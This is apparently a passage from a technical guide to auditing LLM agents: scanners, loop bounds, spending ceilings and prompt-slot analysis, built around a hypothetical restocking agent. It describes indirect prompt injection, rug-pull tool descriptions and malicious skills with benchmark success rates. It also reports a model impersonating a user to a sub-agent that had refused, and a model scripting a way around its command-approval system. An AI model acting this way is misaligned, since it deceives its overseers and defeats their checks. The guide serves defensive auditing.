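Li and colleagues report case studies, not error rates, so it is unclear how often their rules would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The graph also depends on what the software records, so the trace has a gap if the scaffold doesn't log how it assembled a prompt or what it read from memory. The parts labelled "goal" and "reasoning" are reconstructed from the run's records and, like the agent's confession in the database case, are at best indirect evidence of the operative goal.

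### Facts that source code doesn't contain

Finished products such as OpenClaw, which AgentFlow excludes, also contain code that builds prompts, loads skills and checks permissions. Deployers of these products depend on this code but did not write it. In June, Zhang, Li and colleagues examined it with a set of rules called ClawAudit (*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, 2026).

They started from security flaws that OpenClaw's maintainers had disclosed, and kept 446 for which they could recover the faulty source code. They wrote their rules using the 229 flaws published before 1 April 2026, then tested the rules once on the 217 published later. The rules run on two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL.

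| Scanner | Later flaws detected with standard rules | Later flaws detected with ClawAudit added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Standard rules did badly because they mostly describe faults in ordinary web applications. The improvement is large, though the scoring was generous. A scanner got credit for a flaw if it raised any warning in a file that the fix changed, even if the warning was about something else.

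The results on OpenClaw's current code were much less encouraging. The two versions of ClawAudit produced 3,473 and 3,756 warnings. A reviewer checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample matched the fault the rule described, a precision of 12%. If that rate held throughout, an auditor would read about eight warnings to find one worth pursuing. The program's size was also a problem for CodeQL, and 21 of its 104 standard queries did not finish within four hours.

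Better rules would reduce the false alarms, but some faults don't appear in the code. Zhang, Li and colleagues give the example of an incomplete list of forbidden items. Suppose place_order refuses to buy from suppliers on a blocklist, and someone forgot to add a firm that cheated the company last year. The code that checks the list is correct, so an auditor could learn of the omission only from someone who knows about the firm or from a record of the dispute.

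The same problem arises when security depends on who is entitled to a resource or which text is secret. An auditor can't tell from the restocking agent's code who is allowed to edit the supplier notes on the company wiki, or whether the company regards its stock levels as confidential. Other facts can be learned only from a run, such as whether something the agent stored in memory later appears in a prompt. The auditor has to get these facts from staff, company records, logs or the settings of other systems. An auditor who works from source code alone should list in the report which of these facts were assumed.

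### Testing whether a path works

An auditor can also run the agent and try to make it follow a suspicious path. AgentLens, a tool presented in *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026), does this automatically. It maps the agent's code and configuration, marks known types of weakness and existing safeguards on the map, and looks for paths that lead from something an outsider can influence to a dangerous operation. For each path, a language model writes a test that resembles the agent's normal work and takes up to five exchanges. AgentLens then checks whether the agent did something it shouldn't have, and security experts review the results.

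Lv and colleagues tried it on five popular coding agents.

| Agent | Suspicious paths tested | Vulnerabilities confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Aider | 19 | 8 |
| MetaGPT | 12 | 6 |
| Goose | 12 | 12 |
| Cline | 16 | 8 |
| Roo-Code | 11 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 44 |

An audit took 40 minutes on average. Twelve of the vulnerabilities now have entries in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws. AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents. AgentFuzz, an earlier testing program, found three there. Agent Audit, the scanner described above, gave only false alarms, some of them about dummy passwords in test files.

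A safeguard can appear on the map and still leave a path unsafe, as one confirmed case shows. Aider asks the user to confirm before it fetches a web page, but neither the confirmation step nor the fetching code checks whether the address leads to an internal system. An auditor might see the approval step and consider the path safe, while a user might approve an internal address without recognising it as one.

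A failed test is harder to interpret, because the 26 paths that AgentLens didn't confirm may be blocked, or they may need a different test or a longer conversation. Lv and colleagues also measured AgentLens against 20 known flaws in OpenClaw. It found 15, missed five and raised no false alarms. The underlying model alone found at most two in each of three attempts.

The restocking agent's auditor could run a similar test on a copy connected to an imitation purchasing service. The auditor would send supplier emails to the negotiator, each containing a harmless request for a marked item costing $2,001, and check whether the order arrives. If it arrives even once, the $2,000 cap can be bypassed through this path. If it doesn't arrive in 300 runs, the auditor can reasonably conclude that emails like these succeed less than 1% of the time. A more persuasive email might still succeed more often,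 so the deployer should block the path in code anyway.

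## Stopping conditions and spending limits

An agent works by repeating a loop, so the auditor's graph will almost always contain at least one. The third claim about a bounded agent is that its running time and spending are limited. That depends on whether every loop has to end and how much the agent can spend before then.

### How a run ends

Most runs end when the model stops requesting tools. OpenAI's *Running agents*, part of its Agents SDK documentation, adds that the final response must also match the output type the developer specified. A run can also end when it reaches a limit on turns, time or money, when an error occurs, or when a person stops it.

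If only the model can end a run, the run continues for as long as the model requests tools. The restocking agent's ordinary run finishes after four turns, which is evidence that the model usually stops, but not that anything would end the run if the model kept requesting tools. A turn limit in the scaffold would end the run whatever the model outputs, because the scaffold counts the turns.

A person can stop an agent only while watching it, and the restocking agent may be running at three in the morning with nobody watching. A request for approval doesn't end a run either, since OpenAI's SDK can save the waiting run and continue it later.

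The logs often show how each run ended. Anthropic's kit labels every result by whether the run finished normally, reached the turn limit or reached the budget limit. If 300 of the restocking agent's 720 runs in a month ended at the 40-turn limit, that would be good evidence that the model often has no clear stopping point. However, OpenAI's SDK lets a developer replace the turn-limit error with an ordinary final answer, so the auditor should check the code for this before counting.

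### Effective bounds

An effective bound is a limit that covers the whole repeated path and that the model's output cannot lift. Many limits meet only one of these conditions.

Bisheng, an open-source project, contains a loop that keeps calling a model as long as the model's last response ended in a tool request. The code has a visible exit, but only the model can trigger it. A limit can also apply to only part of an agent's run. Suppose the restocking agent's negotiator may take at most ten turns, but the main agent restarts it whenever it fails. The number of negotiations, and therefore the total number of turns, is then unlimited.

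*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a program from July 2026 that searches for loops without an effective bound. The name stands for "infinite agentic loop", which is slightly misleading, because such a loop may well end in practice. The fault is that nothing in the code makes it end. IAL-Scan works in three main steps, and an auditor can follow the same steps by hand:

1. Recover the repeated path. IAL-Scan converts code written for eight frameworks into a common set of facts about loops, retries, model calls, tool calls, stored data, exits and limits. It connects these facts in a graph and looks for groups of nodes that can all reach one another, since execution can go round such a group repeatedly. It ignores exits and limits during this search. It keeps a group only if the agent can reach it and if each repetition costs something or adds to the agent's stored data.
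2. Find what controls the continuation. This may be a fixed condition, the model's output, a tool's result, an error, the state of some outside system, or a mixture.
3. Check whether a bound covers the path. A limit counts only if it constrains whatever controls the repetition, or the part of the program that contains the whole path.

The third step ends with one of eight statuses. The paper names them but doesn't define each one, so the examples below show one reasonable reading.

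| Status | Does IAL-Scan count the path as covered? | How it might arise for the restocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verified bound | Yes | The scaffold ends every run after 40 turns |
| Framework default bound | Yes | The deployer set no limit, but the framework has one |
| Configuration-dependent bound | Yes | The scaffold reads the turn limit from an environment variable |
| Missing bound | No | A failed search repeats until it succeeds |
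| Weak bound | No | The prompt asks the model to stop after three suppliers |
| Disabled bound | No | The deployer has switched the turn limit off |
| Ineffective bound | No | The limit covers each negotiation but not the restarts |
| Bypassed bound | No | An error handler resumes the run with a fresh count |

An auditor should be stricter than IAL-Scan about framework defaults and bounds that depend on configuration. A default can change when the deployer updates the framework, and an environment variable may be missing on the machine that runs the agent. The auditor should record both the actual value and where the code reads it.

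### A loop in an NVIDIA blueprint

One of the loops IAL-Scan found is in NVIDIA's published blueprint for building a virtual assistant. A function calls the model, and if the response contains neither a tool request nor usable text, the function adds "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again.

Each empty response therefore leads to another model call with a longer conversation. The loop continues until the model returns a tool request or some text, so the model's output determines when it ends. The loop has no retry limit, time limit or cap on the conversation's length, so its status is "missing bound".

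The developers presumably expected empty responses to be rare and one retry to be enough, which is probably true on most days. But if a fault made every response empty, the assistant would keep calling the model, and each call would cost slightly more than the last because the conversation grows. A counter that raises an error after three retries would prevent this.

The function looks like a single step in a LangGraph workflow. If it is, LangGraph's own limit on steps would not stop the retries, because they all happen inside that one step.

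### What IAL-Scan found and missed

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub. The static analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. A language model, GPT-5.5, filtered these down to 74, which two of the researchers reviewed by hand. They confirmed 68 loops without an effective bound, in 47 projects. The other six had a bound that IAL-Scan missed, such as a default limit of three iterations.

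The most common faults were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls without a limit (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). LangGraph projects accounted for 23 of the 68, even though LangGraph has a default limit.

The researchers also tried GPT-5.5 without IAL-Scan on the 264 projects. It found 50 of the 68 loops as part of a general coding agent, and 23 when it read the code file by file. The comparison favours IAL-Scan, because the 68 loops are the ones IAL-Scan had found. The other two methods were also limited to three minutes per project, and the file-by-file method covered at most 80 files and 3,000 characters of each. The file-by-file method's low score still makes sense, since a loop's path often crosses several files.

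The number of loops that IAL-Scan missed is unknown. The researchers reviewed 239 places that only the other two methods had flagged and found seven real failures there, but all three methods may have missed others. An auditor therefore can't treat a clean result as proof that an agent stops, or reliably estimate from the 47 projects how common the problem is.

An auditor checking a single agent should probably skip the language model's filter. In three runs on the same candidates, the filter kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. The 340 unfiltered candidates average little more than one per affected project, so an auditor can read all of them, and about one in five will be a real fault.

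IAL-Scan is also designed to exclude agents that merely make no progress. It would report nothing if the restocking agent kept comparing the same suppliers, because the turn limit covers that loop.

### Limits in common frameworks

The defaults differ so much that an auditor has to look up the one that applies. Anthropic's kit has no turn or spending limit unless the deployer sets one. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time for Docker's agents, all of them off by default. (Tokens are the fragments of text by which model providers measure and charge for use.) The JavaScript version of OpenAI's SDK stops after 10 turns by default, according to OpenAI's release notes, but a developer can switch the limit off by setting it to null. LangGraph's limit is 25 steps by default, according to LangChain's *recursion_limit*. Deep Agents is built on LangGraph but sets the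 same limit to 10,000, according to a forum post, *How much can I customize LLM calls in createDeepAgent()?*

LangGraph's `recursionLimit` counts steps, which are different from turns or tool calls. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished under a limit of 50. A reply explained that each model call takes one step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls it contains. The run therefore used about 33 to 35 steps. An auditor who read the 50 as a limit on tool calls would have underestimated how many the agent could make by at least ten.

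Reaching a limit may only interrupt the agent. When LangGraph stops a run that saves its state, the deployer's code can resume it from the last saved step with a higher limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* advises developers who reach the limit to check for an infinite loop or, if the workflow is complex, to pass a higher limit, such as 1,000. That advice is reasonable for a person who has looked into the cause, but code that automatically raises the limit after every error would make it ineffective.

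The limit in the code may also differ from the one in force. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf had set LangGraph's recursion limit to 100. The setting worked on the developer's own computer, but the hosted version still stopped at 25. That mistake didn't increase spending, but the limit in force could just as easily have been higher than the one in the code.

Even a limit that works as documented may cover less than its name implies. In Anthropic's kit, if another message is waiting when a run reaches its turn limit, the scaffold starts on that message and resets the count. If the restocking agent's negotiator worked this way and a supplier's mail system replied automatically to every email, each reply could give the negotiator another full set of turns. A spending limit handles this case better because Anthropic's kit keeps a running total across messages, although a command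 that clears the conversation resets that total.

### The most an agent can spend

An auditor can calculate a ceiling on the agent's spending from four numbers:

> Spending per period ≤ runs per period × turns per run × calls per turn × limit per call

The result is a worst case. It assumes that the model requests the most expensive permitted action at every opportunity, so it holds however badly the model behaves.

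For the restocking agent, the calculation has to set run_python aside, because it can bypass the $2,000 check in place_order. Assume that the deployer has closed that route, and that the scaffold accepts only one order per turn. The scheduler starts 24 runs a day, which makes 720 in a 30-day month. Each run has up to 40 turns, and each order can reach $2,000:

> 720 × 40 × 1 × $2,000 = $57.6 million

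The prompt sets a monthly limit of $20,000, but the agent could spend 2,880 times that amount even with the turn limit and the order limit working as the deployer intended. A single run could place $80,000 of orders, so the agent could exceed its monthly limit with the eleventh order of its first hour.

The auditor needs separate evidence for each of the four numbers. The auditor should check whether anything besides the scheduler can start a run, such as an employee or a restart after a crash. The code also has to enforce the assumed limit of one order per turn, because a model can request several tools at once. In nirgi's run, the model requested almost four tools per round on average. At that rate, the restocking agent's ceiling would exceed $200 million. If place_order automatically resubmits an order after a time-out, a single call could buy the same goods twice.

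Keeping the worst case within $20,000 by lowering the order limit would mean capping each order at about 69 cents, which is impractical. A monthly limit needs a running total, which the per-order check doesn't have. The deployer could change place_order to look up the month's spending before each purchase and refuse any order that would take it above $20,000. If two runs can overlap, the code must also reserve the money before it submits the order. Otherwise both runs could read a total of $19,000 and spend another $1,000 each.

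A limit enforced outside the agent makes the calculation unnecessary. Suppose the purchasing service charges every order to one account, and the bank rejects any payment that would take the month's total above $25,000. The agent can then spend at most $25,000 a month, however many runs, turns and calls there are. The bank's limit also covers orders sent through run_python, provided they can draw only on that account. It is still $5,000 above the limit in the prompt, but the company can decide whether to accept the difference.

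The auditor should check that suppliers require payment before they accept an order. If they send invoices instead, the bank could reject the payments after the agent has committed the company to buying $100,000 of paper. The auditor should also check the period each limit covers. An agent with a limit of $25,000 per calendar month could spend $25,000 on 31 January and another $25,000 the next day.

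### Sub-agents and the cost of model calls

For a system with several agents, the auditor applies the formula to each agent and adds the results. A sub-agent's number of runs is the number of times other agents can start it.

The negotiator adds nothing to the restocking agent's purchases, because it has no purchasing tool once run_python is set aside. But suppose the deployer gave it place_order and its own limit of 40 turns. The main agent could start a new negotiator on each of its 40 turns, so one hourly run could produce 1,600 orders. Over a month, the ceiling would be:

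> 720 × 40 × 40 × $2,000 = $2.304 billion

If negotiators could start further negotiators, each extra level would multiply the total again. The deployer should therefore limit how often and how deeply agents can delegate. A reply in *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?* suggests counting sub-agent calls and refusing to delegate once the count reaches a maximum, which in its example is two per run.

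A shared budget is simpler, provided every agent draws on it. Docker offers a budget that covers every agent in a run, as well as named budgets that cover only the agents configured to use them. An auditor who finds a named budget should check which agents use it, because a new sub-agent could have been left out.

The company also pays for the model calls themselves. Their cost grows faster than the number of turns. As the documentation of Strands Agents, another kit for building agents, points out, the input to each call includes the previous turns. If the first prompt has *p* tokens and each turn adds *d* more, the total input over *n* turns is:

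> *np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

If an agent starts with a 5,000-token prompt and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a four-turn run uses 26,000 input tokens and a 40-turn run uses 980,000. The longer run has ten times as many turns but uses almost 38 times as many input tokens.

These figures are estimates, since a tool could return far more text than usual. The auditor can calculate a ceiling on input costs from the largest input the model accepts. If that is 200,000 tokens, 720 runs of 40 turns use at most 5.76 billion input tokens, which would cost $11,520 at $2 per million. The model's output, any sub-agents and any automatic retries would add to this. Providers often charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, so the bill would probably be much lower.

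### Where a limit sits and who can change it

The same $20,000 limit can be almost worthless or very strong, depending on where the deployer puts it.

| Location | What it can limit | Who can usually change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anything the deployer can describe | Anyone who can edit the prompt | The model may not follow it |
| Scaffold | Turns, time, order sizes and running totals | Developers, and anyone who can change the settings | Actions can bypass the scaffold |
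| Model provider's account | The cost of model calls | The account's administrators | It doesn't count purchases |
| Bank or purchasing account | Money paid to suppliers | Finance staff or the account's owner | It may not cover invoices or other accounts |

The agent must not appear in the third column. If run_python can write to the file that stores the monthly total, code the model writes could reset the total to zero. The limit would then not meet the definition of an effective bound, because the model's output could lift it.

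An agent can also remove a spending limit set on a provider account if it can read an administrator's key. OpenAI's *Spend Limit* documents a single request that deletes an organisation's spending limit with only that key. An agent doesn't need an administrator's key to use a model, so the auditor should check that the agent's process can't read one.

OpenAI introduced hard spending limits on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A customer can set a monthly limit for a whole organisation or one project, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* also describes limits for a single API key. Once recorded spending reaches the limit, OpenAI rejects further requests. According to its *Spend limits*, enforcement isn't instantaneous, so spending can slightly exceed the limit.

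Spending can also exceed Anthropic's budget, because the scaffold can calculate the cost of a response only after receiving it. The excess can be as large as the cost of that response, plus what any running sub-agents spend before they stop. An auditor should add a margin for this, or ask the deployer to set the limit a little lower.

OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* explains how to set a spending alert in Terraform, a tool for managing accounts through configuration files. The alert is easy to mistake for a limit, but it only sends an email when spending reaches a threshold, and the agent can continue. An auditor who finds a figure of $500 in such a file should check whether OpenAI rejects requests at $500 or only reports them. In *Project limits not being respected*, an older complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user reports setting a project's budget to $1, receiving a warning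 email and still being able to make calls. The user also reports that a project owner could change the budget, despite a message on the page that only the organisation's owners could do so.

A limit on the provider's account gives little protection against bad purchases. If a model call costs one cent, a $100 limit allows 10,000 calls, and each could request a $2,000 order. The company needs a separate limit on what it pays suppliers.

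For each limit, the auditor should ask for a list of the people who can change it and a record of past changes. A bank limit is usually the strongest evidence, because the people who write the agent's code often can't change it, and the auditor can later check payment records to confirm that the bank enforced it. But if the same developer controls the prompt, the code and the bank account, the limits aren't independent, because one person can change them all.

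### Short runs and open-ended goals

Limiting each run doesn't prevent an agent from pursuing an open-ended goal across many runs. The restocking agent's runs all end within 40 turns, but the scheduler starts another one every hour, so together they can take 28,800 turns a month. If each run looks for cheaper paper, the search continues for as long as the scheduler keeps starting runs.

Saved state makes this easier. Suppose an agent reaches its turn limit after saving a note that it has asked 19 suppliers for a price and has six left to try. On the next run, it reads the note and continues from there. OpenAI's SDK can also load the conversation history before each run, and Anthropic's kit can restore everything from an earlier session, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. These features are useful for long tasks, but they also mean that an agent may resume a task after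 a run ends.

An agent without saved state can also repeat itself indefinitely, by asking the same suppliers again each hour. The auditor should therefore list everything that can start a run and everything that survives from one run to the next, such as notes, conversation histories, unfinished tasks and emails awaiting a reply. They should also check whether the agent can start its own runs, for example by using run_python to change the schedule. If it can, the number of runs per period is not fixed and the spending formula gives no upper limit.

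A goal can be bounded even if the agent runs on a repeating schedule. Offices keep using paper, so somebody has to keep checking the stock. To test whether a goal is bounded, an auditor can ask what the next run would do if the previous one had succeeded completely and nothing had changed since. With the rewritten prompt from earlier, the agent would check the 40 items, find enough of each in stock or on order, and stop. It could still look for a lower price if it had the original prompt.

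The deployer can limit a longer task by giving it a budget shared across runs. For example, the scaffold could allow three price requests per item per month and store the count where the agent can't change it. Later runs that month could then use only the requests that earlier runs had left, even if the model still treated "the lowest possible cost" as a goal it hadn't reached.

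## Prompts assembled at run time and retrieved instructions

A spending limit enforced in code applies regardless of what text the model receives. The auditor's conclusions about the stated goal are less reliable, because the auditor based them on the deployer's files, and the scaffold adds other text before every call. Along with the system prompt, the restocking agent's model receives supplier notes, stock counts, search results and reports from the negotiator. Most of these could contain a sentence that reads like an instruction.

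The rendered prompt is the full text the model receives on a given call. A slot is a place in that text that the scaffold fills while the agent runs, for example with the date or supplier notes. Static review covers all of the fixed text, but for many slots it can only show where the contents come from.

### From template to rendered prompt

Suppose the restocking agent's owner has extended it to save notes between runs, get search_suppliers from another company's MCP server, and load a file of instructions for the office it is buying for. The first prompt of a run might then look like this, with invented token counts that add up to the 5,000 tokens in the earlier cost estimate.

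| Part of the prompt, in order | Tokens | Where the text comes from | In the reviewed repository? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt template | 500 | Prompt file | Yes |
| Date, office name, month's spending | 50 | Clock, settings and order records | No |
| Notes from earlier runs | 450 | The model | No |
| Supplier notes | 2,000 | Company wiki | No |
| Descriptions of the company's own tools | 500 | Tool code | Yes |
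| Description of search_suppliers | 700 | Another company's server | No |
| Instructions for this office | 800 | Shared folder | No |
| Model responses, tool results and the negotiator's reports | None at first, then about 1,000 a turn | The run itself | No |

Only 1,000 of the first 5,000 tokens, or 20%, are in the repository. The share falls as the run continues, to 12.5% on the fourth call and about 2% on the fortieth.

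Nobody seems to have published measurements of this share for real agents, but an auditor can easily measure it for a particular agent by saving a rendered prompt, deleting every passage that also appears in the reviewed files, and counting what remains. Thousands of tokens of stock counts may be harmless, so a low share isn't a fault in itself, but even one sentence in the supplier notes can change what the agent is trying to do.

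Saved notes need a separate check because text can survive in them after someone removes the original. If the model copies a supplier's tip from the wiki into its notes on Monday, the tip will still be in Friday's prompt even if an employee deletes it from the wiki on Tuesday. In the ClawAudit rules, Zhang, Li and colleagues treat the code that writes to memory as an entry point for untrusted text, alongside the code that builds the prompt.

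The instructions that one agent writes for another aren't in any file, because a model composes them during the run, and they can misstate what the user wanted. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a case from its internal use in which a sub-agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 started a second sub-agent and wrote to it in the user's name, claiming that the user had written the review, when the user had only typed "post". Anthropic found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and in this case an automatic check blocked the command. But if the restocking agent's main model told the negotiator that the office manager had approved a bulk purchase, the negotiator would have no way to verify this.

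### Slot analysis

To find the slots, the auditor starts at the line of code that sends the prompt to the model and works backwards until they have identified every piece of the prompt as either fixed text or a slot. Zhang and colleagues' Agent Audit scanner can help because it is designed to flag Python code that inserts user input into a system prompt, but it would probably miss a wiki page that one function downloads and another adds to the prompt.

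The auditor then answers five questions about each slot:

1. What is its source?
2. Who can write to that source, directly or by getting someone else to copy text into it?
3. Are its possible values fixed (always the same), listed (chosen from a set the auditor can read) or open (any text at all)?
4. Where does the text land in the prompt?
5. Could the text change the goal?

For the restocking agent, the main entries would be as follows.

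| Slot and source | Who can write to it | Possible values | Where it lands | Could it change the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompt file, from an environment variable | Whoever configures the machine | Listed: two files | It determines the whole system prompt | Yes, so the auditor reads both files |
| Date, from the computer's clock | Administrators | Any date | System prompt | No |
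| Supplier notes, from the company wiki | Any employee, and suppliers whose text an employee pastes in | Open | System prompt | Yes |
| Notes from earlier runs | The model, and indirectly anyone whose text it reads | Open | System prompt | Yes |
| Stock counts, from read_inventory | Warehouse staff | Numbers, if the code checks | Tool result | No, but a wrong count changes the order |
| Search results, from search_suppliers | Suppliers and the server's owner | Open | Tool result | Yes |
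| Supplier emails, from the mailbox function | Anyone who knows the address | Open | Negotiator's conversation | Yes |
| Negotiator's report | The negotiator's model, and indirectly any supplier | Open | Tool result | Yes |

The third column depends on the code, not on what the slot usually contains. A stock-count slot normally holds a number, but it is open if the inventory system also returns a free-text comment and the scaffold passes it on. The auditor can test this by putting a harmless sentence in the comment field of a copy and checking whether it appears in the rendered prompt.

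Where the scaffold inserts retrieved text matters because providers generally train models to give a system prompt more weight than a tool result. The scaffold pastes the supplier notes beside the deployer's own instructions, which gives the notes unwarranted weight. Pasted text can cause trouble even in a less privileged position. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* says developers may notice the model following instructions inside text a user has pasted, and advises them to mark such text.

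### One sentence in the supplier notes

Any employee can edit the wiki page of supplier notes. Suppose someone notices that paper is cheaper by the pallet and adds "always order the largest pack". It's a sensible tip for a person, who would ignore it if the store room were full.

The agent needs 12 boxes, and a pallet of 48 costs $1,920, so place_order accepts the order. The original system prompt sets no upper stock level, so it doesn't contradict the tip, and the phrase "at the lowest possible cost" even supports it. The rewritten prompt includes the instruction "order just enough to reach the item's target level", which contradicts the tip, but both are in the same system prompt and the model might follow either.

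If the agent applied the tip to all 40 items at about $1,900 each, it would order $76,000 of supplies. The running total suggested earlier would stop it after ten orders, at $19,000. That would protect the budget, but the office would have a large stock of ten items and could not restock the other 30 until the next month.

A legitimate document can also widen the task more subtly. The wiki page might link to the purchasing department's handbook, and an update might make the scaffold include linked pages. If the handbook tells buyers to review supplier contracts every quarter and look for savings, the agent could treat those duties as its own. It would then again have the open-ended goal that the deployer removed from the prompt, even though the handbook is accurate and everyone involved meant well.

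Agents are prone to following planted instructions because their job often includes following instructions in files. A coding agent, for example, is supposed to follow a project's setup guide. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as ordinary prerequisites and carried them out along with the requested work. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a finished task is poor evidence that the agent did only that task.

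### Indirect prompt injection

Deliberately planting such text is called indirect prompt injection. The attack works because the model receives the deployer's instructions and the retrieved material as one sequence of text, and only its training inclines it to treat them differently. Nguyen and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues (2023) with characterising the threat and demonstrating it on deployed systems, including attacks that stole data. AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, made the problem easier to measure. It gives an agent ordinary tasks such as handling email and bank payments, plants instructions in the data, and records whether the agent finishes its task and whether the attack succeeds.

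In the largest recent test with human attackers, a public competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action without revealing it in the final answer. In one scenario, an email assistant had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the agent's conversation and try again, which real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn.

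Nguyen and colleagues found higher rates with agents that can run any shell command. On average across 19 models, 19.6% of attacks influenced what the agent did, and the worst model followed 41.9% of them. Another model graded these runs, and a comparison with human graders suggests it missed some successful attacks. Models explicitly refused in at most 1% of runs.

Newer models do better on some tests, but results depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's figures for Fable 5.1 show that even a single model's rate can vary a lot.

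| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no injection safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from competitions | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Browser tasks | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, trained attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger trained attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In the first test, an attacker given 15 attempts at a scenario had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. Among models from other companies, the lowest figure was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. In the last test, the attacking program had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, which is far more help than a dishonest paper supplier would have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

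Anthropic's safety filters divert some requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In that last test, about 64% of the requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came through that model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. The model named in a configuration file may therefore not be the one that reads the prompt, so logs should record which model answered each call.

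Whether a planted instruction succeeds also depends on the slot it fills. *LivePI* (2026) found that instructions planted in group chats succeeded against every model it tested, whereas instructions in email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time. It attributes the group-chat result at least partly to how the agent handles chat messages. The restocking agent's negotiator reads email, but the lower success rates might no longer apply if it moved to a chat service.

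The scaffold also affects whether an attack works. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had worked in their simple test agent and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, where only 22.4% still worked. Some of the drop may be chance, because an attack that succeeded once might fail on a second try even in the same scaffold. Still, a model's published attack success rate is only a rough guide to the rate for an agent built on it.

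*AgentCanary* (2026) stresses that a low success rate can add up when an agent runs often. The restocking agent starts 720 runs a month, and all of them read the same wiki page, so an attacker only has to plant a sentence there once. If that sentence had a 0.1% chance of success on each run, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in the month would be 1 − 0.999^720, or about 51%. The runs aren't really independent, since a model that resists a sentence once will probably resist it again.

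### Tool descriptions and skills that change after approval

A tool description is part of the prompt, even though it looks like documentation. Yang and colleagues point out that the model treats it as trusted context, so whoever writes the description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls the tool. In an attack known as a rug pull, the owner of an MCP server could offer a harmless description until the deployer approves the tool, then replace that description with a malicious one.

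An honest update can also do harm. The company behind search_suppliers might add "for best results, compare as many suppliers as possible" to the tool's description. That would be good advice for most customers, but it would conflict with the restocking agent's limit of three.

Agent Audit can connect to a running server and list its tools without using them. It then checks the descriptions for text that overrides instructions, sends data elsewhere or interferes with other tools. It also has a rule for detecting changes from an approved baseline. A deployer can also save the approved descriptions and have the scaffold refuse to connect if the server's current descriptions don't match. This comparison doesn't cover the server's code, which can change while the descriptions stay the same, or the results the server returns.

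Skills raise similar problems. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads when a task seems to need it. An ordinary test run may never load a particular skill, so the auditor has to ask for all the skills available to the agent. Zhang, Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found over 300 malicious skills on public repositories such as ClawHub, and hundreds more that leak credentials through the text the model receives. They also warn that a skill's setup code might run before the agent's permission check, so removing the skill after reading it could be too late.

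An agent can also write its own skills. Anthropic reports that when the system that approves its commands had an outage, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a script to get around future outages and saved the method as a new skill. If a deployer lets an agent write to its skills folder, the entry under "who can write to it" should include the model.

When auditors use a language model to read skills, text planted in those skills can influence that model too. Yang and colleagues therefore designed their scanner to treat the files it examines as untrusted.

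### Approved files and narrower slots

The simplest remedy is to restrict an open slot to a list of approved files. The deployer records each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's exact contents, so changing even one comma changes the hash. Before adding a file to the prompt, the scaffold computes its hash again and rejects the file if the result doesn't match the recorded hash.

This fully restores static review for the slots it covers, because the auditor can read every text that may appear there. It suits skills, tool descriptions, the office instructions and the supplier notes. The auditor should check that the scaffold refuses an altered file instead of just logging a warning, and that the agent can't edit the list with run_python. A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone approved it, so whoever approves a file still has to read it with the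 worksheet in mind.

Requiring someone to approve each edit adds work and delay. For example, a supplier's new phone number may have to wait until Monday. If reviews are slow, employees may start putting urgent notes somewhere the scaffold doesn't check.

The deployer can reduce the work by replacing the free text with a form that has fields for each supplier's number, minimum order and usual delivery time, and having the code reject anything else. Employees could then update the figures without approval, because no field would accept an instruction such as "always order the largest pack". They could still enter a minimum order of 5,000 boxes, so the code also needs to limit each figure to a sensible range. The deployer would also lose notes that don't fit the form, such as a warning that one supplier's driver can't use the back entrance.

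None of this works for material that is new every time. Nobody can approve a supplier's email in advance.

### Recording and sampling rendered prompts

For open slots, the deployer can save the full rendered prompt on every call so the auditor can examine what the model received over a period, as in a Type 2 examination. The record should include the tool descriptions, the template version, the contents of each slot and the model that answered. It would also reveal changes to the template itself, such as the unauthorised change that xAI reported in its Grok chatbot's prompt in 2025.

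A log of final answers isn't enough to detect attacks. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' study produced more than 8,600 successful attacks, most of which had to leave no clue in the answer. If the restocking agent reported "ordered printer paper, stock now above reorder level", the report would be true whether it had bought 12 boxes or 48.

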